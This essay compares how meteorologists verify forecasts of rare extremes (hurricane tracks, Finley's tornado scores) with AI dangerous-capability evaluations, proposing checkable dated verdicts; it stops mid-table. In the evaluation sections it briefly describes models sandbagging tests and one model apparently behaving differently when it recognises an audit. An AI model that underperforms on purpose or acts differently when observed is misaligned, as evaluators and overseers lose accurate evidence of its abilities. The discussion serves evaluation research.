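# Lessons for AI evaluation from how meteorologists verify forecasts of rare extreme events

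## How weather forecasts are verified and how dangerous AI capabilities are tested

Forecast verification is the systematic comparison of forecasts with what later happened. Meteorologists have studied it since at least 1884, according to *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of test cases for weather models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could carry out, or help someone carry out, a severely harmful act such as a large cyberattack. Both fields deal with rare, damaging events and have to produce usable judgements before those events happen. Weather services have far more experience because they issue forecasts every day and then see the weather. Few published works compare the two fields directly, so most parallels between them are inferences rather than findings from either field.

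### From observations to a model run

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the highest category. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which forecasts tropical storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, had issued its first forecast for the storm a week earlier. The track was hard to predict because of weak steering winds, large differences between model forecasts, and uncertainty about how quickly the storm would develop, according to slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency.

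Any such forecast starts from measurements. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose models the NHC also consults, receives around 800 million observations a day. After quality control, around 60 million are available to its forecasting system, according to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues in *From space to forecast*. Most come from about 90 satellite instruments that detect radiation, and software infers temperature and humidity from it. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys measure the air more directly and help correct the satellites' biases.

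Weather measurements have errors and leave gaps, so a forecasting center takes a recent short-range forecast and adjusts it, within the laws of physics, until it closely fits the new observations. This adjusted forecast, called the analysis, is a gridded estimate of the actual weather at that moment. A center produces a reanalysis by running one fixed system over decades of old observations, as ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation explains.

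A weather model then carries the analysis forward in time. A physics-based model does this by integrating the equations of the atmosphere, which requires a supercomputer. A machine-learned model starts from the same sort of analysis but applies statistical relationships learned from past weather data, usually a reanalysis. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett points out that the two kinds make different types of error, which helps a forecaster who has both.

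Machine-learned models still depend on physics-based ones. Many were trained on ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF produced with its physics-based system. ECMWF's machine-learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), also takes its starting analysis from that system. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF tested the first version of AIFS with a substantially revised analysis, the model's errors in near-surface temperature grew by up to 20%. The developers had to train the model further on the new analyses.

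### One possible future, or the average of many

The two kinds of model can also differ in what a single forecast represents. Developers have commonly trained machine-learned models on squared error: they square the gap between forecast and outcome, average over many cases, and adjust the model to make that average small. Write X for the uncertain outcome and f for the forecast. Then

E[(X − f)²] = Var(X) + (E[X] − f)²

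The first term does not depend on the forecast. The second is zero when f equals E[X], the mean of all the outcomes still possible given the starting data, so that mean is the best forecast under this score.

Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring 100-knot winds to a town or to pass offshore and leave it with 20-knot winds. A forecast of 60 knots is off by 40 either way, for an expected squared error of 1,600. A forecast of 100 knots is right half the time and off by 80 otherwise, for an expected squared error of 3,200. Training on squared error therefore pushes a model towards forecasting 60 knots, which would not occur in either case. A single physics-based run gives one possible future, with winds of either 100 knots or 20, so it looks like real weather but scores worse on average.

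The averaging makes forecast maps look blurred. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, describe AIFS temperature maps as noticeably smoother than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. They attribute this partly to training that rewards "predicting the middle of the distribution", and partly to the network's design and coarser grid. Scoring forecasts by squared error also encourages smoothing. If a forecast has a storm of the right strength at the wrong time, squared error penalizes it twice, once for the missing storm and once for the false one, which McGovern and colleagues call the double penalty. It penalizes a forecast with no storm only once.

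Meteorologists used to compute such scores after the forecast was finished. Models are now often trained using the same scores, so the choice of score shapes the model, as the World Meteorological Organization's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) stresses. The second version of AIFS gives somewhat less smooth and physically more realistic forecasts, but Clare and colleagues found that this did not translate directly into better verification scores. Researchers still dispute whether machine-learned models miss record-breaking events, and the argument about averages does not cover all of these models. *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) points to newer ones, such as GenCast, that generate many possible futures.

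### Ensembles, post-processing and warnings

A single forecast run, however realistic, doesn't show how confident the forecaster should be. Weather services therefore produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time whose spread expresses uncertainty. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 51 members. One uses the best available starting data, and the other 50 use slightly altered data and slightly altered versions of the model. If 36 of the 51 have the temperature passing some level, the raw probability is about 70%. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensemble forecasting, that figure is reliable if the temperature passes the level on 70% of all the occasions with a 70% forecast. Machine-learned ensembles need far less computing power. A run of the first operational version of the AIFS ensemble took less than a minute on one graphics processor, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning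 Process for AIFS ENS*.

Post-processing statistically corrects systematic errors in a model's raw output, using the model's recent record. Trotta and colleagues describe how Australia's Bureau of Meteorology does this in stages. For each place and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), the system calculates the model's average error over the previous 30 days and subtracts it from the forecast. It turns the corrected forecasts into probabilities of passing various thresholds. Then it sorts the past month's probabilities into seven bins and compares the probabilities in each bin with how often the threshold was passed. If forecasts of around 70% came true only 60% of the time, the system lowers new forecasts of 70% towards 60%. Finally, the Bureau can blend several models, giving each a weight based on its past errors.

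Trotta and colleagues ran AIFS through these stages without changing any settings and got gains comparable to those for physics-based models. A blend of AIFS and two physics-based forecasts beat a blend of the two physics-based forecasts alone. The results cover about 16 weeks, none of them in summer, and the team checked reliability at thresholds near the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the observations. This is good evidence about ordinary weather but weak evidence about extremes, since a 30-day window will seldom contain one.

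For hurricanes, the National Hurricane Center uses consensus aids that combine several models. One of them, HCCA, weights its component models by past performance and is designed to correct their biases. Human specialists consider all this guidance and write the official forecast. Every six hours, they forecast the storm's position and maximum wind at intervals out to five days. For US coasts, the center issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds to arrive, and a warning at 36 hours.

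### Comparing the forecast with the outcome

After a storm, NHC analysts produce a "best track", a smoothed record of where the storm's center was and how strong its winds were. Track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position at the same time. Four days before Melissa's landfall, the NHC forecast a major hurricane over western Jamaica, and that forecast's track error was only 11 nautical miles. The NHC also gave almost three days' notice that Melissa would arrive as a Category 5 hurricane, its director Michael Brennan said in WeatherNation's *Atlantic Hurricane Season Closes Near Normal*.

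One storm is weak evidence about a forecasting method, because some storms are easy and some forecasts are lucky. The center therefore averages over whole seasons and reports skill as well as error. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, the NHC's review of its own 2025 season, define it this way:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

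The baseline for track forecasts is a simple statistical model that uses past storms and the current storm's motion, but no data on the present state of the atmosphere. In 2025, official 48-hour Atlantic track forecasts were off by an average of 53.4 nautical miles and the baseline by 190.6, a skill of 72%.

A forecaster's error can grow even as its skill improves. In 2025, the official five-day forecasts of Atlantic wind strength were off by 20.4 knots, 50% more than the 13.6 knots of the previous five years. But the baseline's error nearly doubled, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, because the season's storms were unusually hard to predict. Skill, the percentage by which the official error is smaller than the baseline's, therefore rose from about 32% to 46%.

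Much of the difficulty came from rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum winds within 24 hours. About 10% of the Atlantic forecasts in 2025 involved it. That share is a base rate, which is how often an event happens across all cases, regardless of the forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues say the high share of such cases was the main reason the NHC missed its official target for 48-hour wind errors. A change in the base rate can therefore change an average score even when the forecasters are as skilled as before.

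To compare models fairly, the National Hurricane Center scores them all on the same set of forecasts, so that no model looks better because it produced no forecasts on the difficult days.

### Operational use in late 2026

Both kinds of model are now in daily use. ECMWF began running its machine-learned ensemble alongside its physics-based system on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025) and upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026. The NHC began using machine-learned models in operations in late June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, its operations chief Dan Brown told AFP (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

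DeepMind's model predicted tracks very well in its first season. The table gives average track errors for 2025, in nautical miles, from Cangialosi and colleagues. The DeepMind figures are for its ensemble mean.

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: forecasts | E. Pacific: official | E. Pacific: DeepMind | E. Pacific: forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 h | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
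| 48 h | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 116 |
| 72 h | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| 96 h | 113.9 | 111.7 | 78 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 66 |
| 120 h | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with Hogsett's statement, in the same National Weather Service interview, that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, because in 2025 the official track forecasts mostly did not. However, the samples are small, especially at five days, and successive forecasts of one storm tend to have similar errors, so 49 forecasts provide less information than forecasts of 49 separate storms would. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate human forecasters from the new models, because forecasters had begun using those models as guidance during the season.

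DeepMind's lead has lasted into a second year. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that, through 6 September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. On storm strength, DeepMind's model was only about as accurate as the NHC, and the HCCA consensus did best. In October, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would hit southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). The hurricane came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle.

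A model that does well at one forecasting task may do badly at another. ECMWF's machine-learned model was also strong on tracks in 2025, but Lowry calls its forecasts of storm strength "absolutely atrocious", worse than simple climatology. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction for the model's single-run version, which cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The ensemble version still had no correction in September. Brown instead complains that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one cycle to the next, so specialists have to decide which models to trust.

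### Murphy's three senses of a good forecast

The meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three things people mean when they call a forecast good, which McGovern and colleagues summarise as consistency, quality and value.

Consistency means that the forecast matches the forecaster's own best judgement. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of a flood but announces 60% to avoid blame has issued an inconsistent forecast, even if the flood comes. Quality is how closely forecasts match observations, as measured by error and skill. Value is the benefit to the people who use the forecast.

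Quality does not guarantee value. In a heat wave, the night-time minimum matters because people who cannot cool down overnight are more likely to die. A model with a very low global average error may still predict that minimum poorly. Increasing a forecast's value can even mean accepting lower quality. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped about while the NHC's shifted gradually east. Lowry explains that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials must decide on evacuations and cannot reverse them every six hours. Forecasters also call this steadiness "consistency", but Murphy used the word to mean that a forecast matches the forecaster's actual judgment, so a forecaster whose judgment changes every six hours is consistent in his sense only if the forecast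 changes too.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

AI developers need to find out whether a new model is dangerous before it causes a disaster. Their evaluators start from a threat model, an account of how someone could cause severe harm with the AI model's help, or how an AI system could cause it on its own. For example, an attacker might use the model to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The choice of threat model limits the rest of the evaluation, because evaluators do not test for threats they have not thought of.

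Evaluators can't stage the real attack, so they use a proxy task that is safe to run and can be scored. For the software threat, the task might use a collection of programs with known flaws. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain the limits of such a score in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. Real attacks do not come from that set, and an attacker who isn't bound by the test's rules may get much more out of the model.

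The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators try to draw out the model's full ability. They try different instructions, give the model tools and several attempts, or train it further on the task. They may also use a version without safety training so that it doesn't refuse. Elicitation can change the results greatly. In the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When a Google team's Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, the figure rose to 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several.

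The developer then compares the result with a threshold in its safety framework, the document that sets out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Someone has to decide what score on the proxy task counts as reaching the threshold. If a developer had set that score at half of the buffer-overflow tasks, GPT-4 Turbo would have been far below it with the first set-up and well above it with the second.

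Under these frameworks, developers also try to leave a safety buffer by testing for weaker "precursor" abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this gives dependable warning, because the gap may be smaller than developers expect, or both abilities may appear together.

If a model completes a task, it has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the evaluators may not have found how to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, so developers should not make them their main assurance of safety. For misuse by people, they say it would be enough in principle for evaluators to be better than attackers at eliciting the model's abilities. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as being able to train the model further on the dangerous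 task. They lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or if the developer publishes them.

The standard does not apply to an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester has managed to elicit. It might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on the test. Further training can reveal some hidden abilities, but only where evaluators have examples of success to train on, and they have none for a kind of attack that nobody has invented yet.

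## Treating a capability evaluation as a forecast that can be checked

The National Hurricane Center's forecasts for Hurricane Melissa named a place, a time and a strength, so analysts could later measure how far off the forecasts were. AI developers tend to end a dangerous-capability evaluation with a sentence such as "the model remains below the threshold", which they publish in a system card, the document that describes their tests of a new model. Nobody can measure the error in that sentence, but developers could learn from meteorologists to word such verdicts so that the error can be measured.

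### Five premises

Hardly anyone has written this argument out, so what follows is a reconstruction. It needs five premises:

1. A verdict such as "below the threshold" implies a prediction.
2. Evaluators can make that prediction exact.
3. Someone will observe the outcome.
4. There will be enough comparable cases to tell a good method from a lucky one.
5. The forecast does not alter what it predicts.

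Routine weather forecasting meets all of these conditions. A 48-hour track forecast gives a storm's predicted position at a stated hour, which can be checked against the best track, the position record compiled after the storm. One Atlantic season can bring more than a hundred such forecasts, and the forecasts do not affect where the storms go.

The verdict of an AI capability evaluation implies a prediction, though a developer might argue that it only reports what happened in a test, or only records which safeguards company policy requires. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) shows why the verdict is more than that. Evaluators who can't get a model to do the proxy tasks conclude that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy. That conclusion covers people and situations outside the test, so it can turn out to be false.

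The same paper lists the conditions the conclusion depends on. For an existing model, evaluators must have considered every relevant route to harm, chosen proxy tasks that measure the real danger, and elicited the model's full ability. The requirement on proxy tasks is demanding because success at the proxy has to be *necessary* for success at the real task. For example, a model's failure to exploit buffer overflows is reassuring only if an attacker needs buffer overflows, and an attacker doesn't need them if the model can persuade an employee to reveal a password.

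Predictions about future models also assume that evaluators track everything that feeds into a model's ability, including algorithms and data quality as well as computing power, and can turn those inputs into accurate forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions. They want regulators to make developers state and defend them, have outside experts review the defense, and halt development where it is inadequate. Listing the assumptions would also help with verification, because if a model later does something its evaluators had ruled out, they can look for the mistake among the listed assumptions.

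A good track record would give some confidence in capability forecasts, they write, but none existed in 2024, and models might become dangerous after too few generations to build one. New models now come faster than that worry might suggest. Anthropic released three successive versions of its Claude Mythos model between June and November 2026. But the versions are closely related and the company tested them in similar ways, so they count as fewer than three independent cases.

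Suppose a developer issues ten independent "below the threshold" verdicts and none of them fails. The chance of such a record is 60% if each verdict has a 5% chance of failing (0.95¹⁰), and 11% if each has a 20% chance (0.8¹⁰). Ten successes are therefore only modest evidence that the failure rate is 5% rather than 20%. Evaluators could enlarge the sample with hindcasts on older models, or by forecasting many smaller test results as well as whether a model crosses the threshold.

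### Four things a verdict may predict

"Below the threshold" can mean several different predictions, and it matters which one the evaluator means because their outcomes become known at very different times.

A capability evaluation may be a prediction about what the same model will do under better elicitation. Evidence that the model has an ability can emerge at any time while someone still has access to the weights, as it did when better supporting software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows. Evidence that a model lacks an ability is harder to get. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound on the model's ability (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR could not establish the bound. A deadline makes the prediction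 easier to settle. "No evaluator will get this model to do X by next November" will be either true or false next November, whatever the model's ultimate limits.

A verdict may instead predict how often the model will misbehave in use. This is the closest case to daily weather forecasting, since a popular model handles so many requests that its developer could compare the predicted rate with the observed one within weeks. But the developer has to notice the misbehavior, and outsiders rarely see the logs. Test results may also be a poor guide to behavior in use if models behave differently when they recognize a test, as Mythos 5.2 apparently did in 43% of the audit transcripts, according to Anthropic figures quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Evidence about behavior sometimes changes a verdict. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1,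 Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Neither phrase has a number attached, so readers can't tell how much the assessment changed.

Predictions about the next model are the most convenient to check, because the developer will test that model within months at the current pace. The existing trend is a natural baseline for them. METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, so a forecaster predicting its successor should have to beat a simple extension of the trend line to show skill, much as the NHC has to beat a simple statistical model.

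Lastly, a verdict may predict whether harm will follow. That harm may never occur, or may occur without anyone recognizing it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to describe the difficulties. Public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack, and sources differ widely in their damage estimates. Attackers are also adopting AI in ways that are hard to see, so there will be fewer and fewer attacks made without AI to compare with. The event itself can be defined precisely. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, addresses risks that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But it is hard to establish how much an AI model contributed to such an event.

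### The biology threshold that Mythos 5.2 did not cross

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that it is the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 but has looser safeguards, and that organizations must apply to use it. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

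The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his review of the system card. Each participant worked with the model on one of two scenarios, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

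Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict, which looks reasonable on these figures, but his agreement is a second opinion and doesn't show how the prediction turned out. He also objects that the prediction is inexact, asking what higher number would have triggered the threshold. A feasibility score of 5 or 8 might have been enough, or perhaps the time saved matters more. Jackson and colleagues make a similar criticism of phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which refer to a real concern but don't specify a quantity to enforce.

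He also doubts that this way of testing will catch a sudden change in the next models in advance, since the results have improved only a little each time. Someone could accept Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 and still share that doubt, because the verdict covers only a model that already exists. The three "not crossed" verdicts in a row for Mythos models are little evidence either way, because a method that could never detect a sudden change would have produced the same verdicts as long as no such change had happened.

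*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that with a single final threshold, every missing piece of evidence counts in favor of "not crossed". It proposes adding several lower levels, with triggers that the developer fixes in advance, so that partial evidence would count in favor of escalating. Models would also cross the lower levels more often than the final one, so evaluators would find out sooner whether their predictions were accurate.

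### The research threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it had met this threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on observations of current ones. The previous day's system card had stated that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two statements are compatible, because the card assesses one model while the filing concerns the company's future research.

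This verdict is explicitly a forecast, and it defines its event more precisely than the biology verdict does. According to Zinner's account of the policy, a company can meet the threshold with a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It can also meet the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. But the filing doesn't identify the future models, give a date, or state the size of the expected speed-up. Without a date, the forecast can't be proved wrong, because the event could always still happen later.

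The outcome will be harder to observe than the factor of two suggests. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than 2. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. By 5 November, AP (2026) was reporting METR's newer finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz gives METR's estimate as about 1.9, and potentially up to 3, and thinks Anthropic was wrong to clear Mythos 5.2. METR had judged in September that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but full automation is a different and higher bar than a twofold acceleration (METR (2026)).

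When estimates are this close to the threshold, the choice of baseline can determine whether they cross it. The NHC can run its baseline model on the same storms as its official forecast, but Anthropic can only estimate how fast its research would have gone over the past year without significant help from AI.

The definition of the forecast event has also changed. Readers had noticed that the older wording could mean a doubling either in the rate of AI progress or in researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified it in version 3.1 of its policy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records further updates to this threshold and to the one for novel weapons. Better definitions are welcome, but a forecaster has to keep the old wording and judge old predictions by it, or the record will mix forecasts of different events.

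Unlike a weather service, which can't affect a storm, Anthropic can also affect this outcome. After concluding that its research is accelerating, it could slow down or put more effort into safety. The forecast would therefore need a condition, such as "if Anthropic continues with its current research plans". The company evidently has forecasts of how future models will perform, because METR lists them among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing. Outsiders can't check the numbers behind the published verdict.

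### If the disaster never happens

Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty, which is that validating a risk model requires comparing it with outcomes, but people build these models to avoid waiting for those outcomes. Insurers can compare their flood risk models with flood records. AI developers have little to compare theirs with, because the catastrophes that worry them have not happened and records of near misses are poor.

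Their argument stops there, but it can go further, because successful precautions remove evidence as well. Suppose an evaluator is undecided between two views of a model. On one view it brings a 20% chance of catastrophe within a year if nobody adds safeguards, and on the other it brings none. The developer adds safeguards that would cut the 20% to 2%, and the year passes quietly. Starting from 50%, the evaluator's belief in the dangerous view should become

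0.98 / (0.98 + 1) ≈ 49.5%

So the evaluator has learned almost nothing from the quiet year. Without the safeguards, a quiet year would have lowered the figure to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or about 44%, which is also a small change. A quiet year is weak evidence when the event is rare, and good precautions make it much weaker.

Meteorologists avoid much of this problem by checking their forecasts against the storm rather than the damage. The NHC can still check its wind forecast if everyone leaves the coast in time and nobody dies. Jackson and colleagues make a distinction that suggests an equivalent for AI, between hazard (what a model is capable of) and harm (actual economic or physical damage). They don't mention hurricane verification, so the parallel is an inference. A filter that blocks dangerous requests can prevent harm without changing what the underlying model can do. Evaluators could therefore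 switch the filter off a year later and test the same weights to see whether "this model can't do X" was correct, even if the safeguards had worked perfectly.

This reply is good for predictions about an existing model but weaker for predictions about the next one, because a developer who expects a dangerous ability may remove the relevant training data or cancel the model, and then the hazard never appears. Capabilities are also harder to observe than wind, which instruments can measure without anyone's cooperation. A capability shows up only if someone tries to elicit it, and for the most dangerous models the developer decides who may try.

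Checking the hazard also doesn't establish how much harm would follow. Jackson and colleagues insist that a capability is a source of risk and not a risk in itself, because attackers, targets and defenses all affect the result. They suggest testing individual steps between the capability and the harm. An uplift study, for example, measures how much better novice hackers do at a challenge when they have unrestricted access to a model. If a risk model assumes that AI doubles a novice's chance of completing one step of an attack, a randomized trial can test that number without a real attack. Even after several such trials, the estimate of total harm could be badly wrong, particularly if attackers find a route that the risk model leaves out.

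### A verdict with a date and a probability

Some verdicts are already almost checkable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns Anthropic's claim that its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of entry-level researchers. The assessment covered the next three months and allowed for modest improvements in scaffolding, the software that supports a model, so it had an event, a period and a condition. But Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A survey can produce a forecast, but checking the forecast requires a later test.

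The biology verdict on Mythos 5.2 could become something like this:

> If ten new expert teams each work for 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5.2 before 9 November 2027, there is a 5% chance that at least two will submit a bacteriophage report that independent graders score 6 out of 10 or higher for feasibility. The teams must use the weights released on 9 November 2026, with the biology safeguards off, and may use any tools available at the time.

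The numbers are invented, and Anthropic would have to choose its own. Fixing the weights and allowing new tools makes this a prediction about better elicitation rather than a later upgrade. Requiring two teams guards against one generous grade. If nobody runs the exercise, the forecast has no outcome, and nobody should count it as a success.

A score of 6 on this exercise isn't the same as replacing a rare expert, so Anthropic would have to explain why it chose that level. Treating the two as equivalent is the proxy assumption from Barnett and Thiergart's list, and the rewritten verdict at least makes it explicit enough for critics to challenge. If two teams did reach the score, that would be evidence against the forecast but wouldn't refute it, since 5% events do happen. Only a collection of such forecasts, marked with a proper scoring rule, could show whether 5% was about right.

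Being exact also carries risks. A developer that has published a trigger may be tempted to stop testing once the result is just below it, and detailed grading criteria in biology could help the wrong people. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop favored sharing the broad findings of risk models widely and reserving the sensitive details for trusted technical bodies, and that approach would work here too. They also generally agreed that evaluators should update a risk model when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. If someone found a much better way to elicit biological knowledge in March 2027, Anthropic could raise its 5% to 15% that week, as the NHC revises its forecasts every six hours, but the original 5% would still count.

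## Counting hits, misses and false alarms when events are rare

Anyone can mark a forecast right or wrong if it has a date and a clearly defined event. But the share of forecasts that came out right, though an obvious way to score a whole set, is close to useless when the events are rare. Meteorologists learned this in 1884, in a dispute over tornado forecasts.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he stated whether conditions in each district were favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually over an eight-hour period. He counted a "favorable" forecast as correct if at least one funnel-shaped cloud passed through the district in that time. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, arranges the results in a two-by-two table:

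| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert said Finley's mistake was to treat forecasting a tornado and forecasting no tornado as equally difficult.

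The share of correct forecasts can also rise when a forecaster catches fewer of the rare events. Finley's eight-hour forecasts were right 98.2% of the time in April and 98.6% in May, although he caught 11 of the 14 cases with a tornado in April and only 8 of 14 in May. The share rose because his false alarms fell from 14 to 2.

### Six measures from four counts

Write a for hits, b for false alarms, c for misses, d for correct negatives and n for the total. Meteorologists use these counts to calculate several standard measures:

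| Measure | Formula | Finley's result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | a / (a + c) | 28/51 = 55% | share of tornado cases he forecast |
| False alarm rate (F) | b / (b + d) | 72/2,752 = 2.6% | share of tornado-free cases for which he forecast a tornado |
| False alarm ratio | b / (a + b) | 72/100 = 72% | share of his tornado forecasts with no tornado |
| Frequency bias | (a + b) / (a + c) | 100/51 = 1.96 | tornado forecasts per tornado case |
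| Threat score | a / (a + b + c) | 28/123 = 0.23 | hits as a share of all cases except correct negatives |
| Gilbert skill score | (a − r) / (a + b + c − r) | 0.22 | threat score with lucky hits removed |

In the last formula, r is the number of hits expected by chance, (a + b)(a + c)/n. Scattering 100 tornado forecasts at random over Finley's 2,803 cases would produce 1.8 hits on average, so chance explains very little of his 28.

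Finley's false alarm rate was 2.6% and his false alarm ratio was 72%, though the two measures have nearly the same name and the same numerator. He seldom forecast a tornado on days without tornadoes, but there were so many of these days that his false alarms outnumbered his hits. Even experts confuse such figures. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from CAWCR, an Australian weather research center, gives the odds that one of his tornado forecasts would be a hit rather than a false alarm as roughly 45 to 1, when they were 28 to 72. The figure of 45 is an odds ratio, which means the odds of a tornado after a "tornado" forecast (28 to 72) were 45 times the odds after a "no tornado" forecast (23 to 2,680).

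No single measure is reliable. A forecaster can get a hit rate of 100% by forecasting a tornado every time, or a false alarm rate of zero by never forecasting one. The philosopher Charles Peirce proposed subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate (H − F), which gives zero for both strategies and 0.52 for Finley's forecasts.

### Why good scores are hard to keep as events get rarer

Two separate problems arise when a forecaster moves to rarer events, and people often confuse them.

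Some measures change with the base rate even if the forecaster is no better or worse. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, give an example with 1,000 cases, a hit rate of 55% and a false alarm rate of 5%. With 100 events among the cases, the threat score works out at 0.38. With 300 events and the same rates, it rises to 0.49. Measures that depend only on the hit rate and false alarm rate don't have this problem. Ferro and Stephenson compare them to a medical test, whose chance of detecting a disease in someone who has it stays the same however many people fall ill.

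Extreme events are also usually harder to forecast, so even the hit rate falls. Ferro and Stephenson took 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland and raised the amount of rain that counted as an event. As the events became rarer, the hit rate and the false alarm rate both fell towards zero, while the odds ratio grew towards infinity.

To see why, suppose the forecaster predicts the event exactly as often as it happens. Under fairly weak conditions, when the base rate p is small, hits make up about

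k × p^β

of all cases, where k is a positive constant and β is at least 1. Dividing by p gives the hit rate, k × p^(β − 1), which shrinks to zero with p whenever β is more than 1. For random forecasts β is 2, because the event happens with probability p and the forecaster independently predicts it with probability p. With equal numbers of forecasts and events, the threat score equals H / (2 − H), so it shrinks too.

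The table shows an invented forecaster with k = 1 and β = 1.2. The last column is Ferro and Stephenson's extremal dependence index (EDI).

| Base rate | Share correct | Hit rate | Threat score | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
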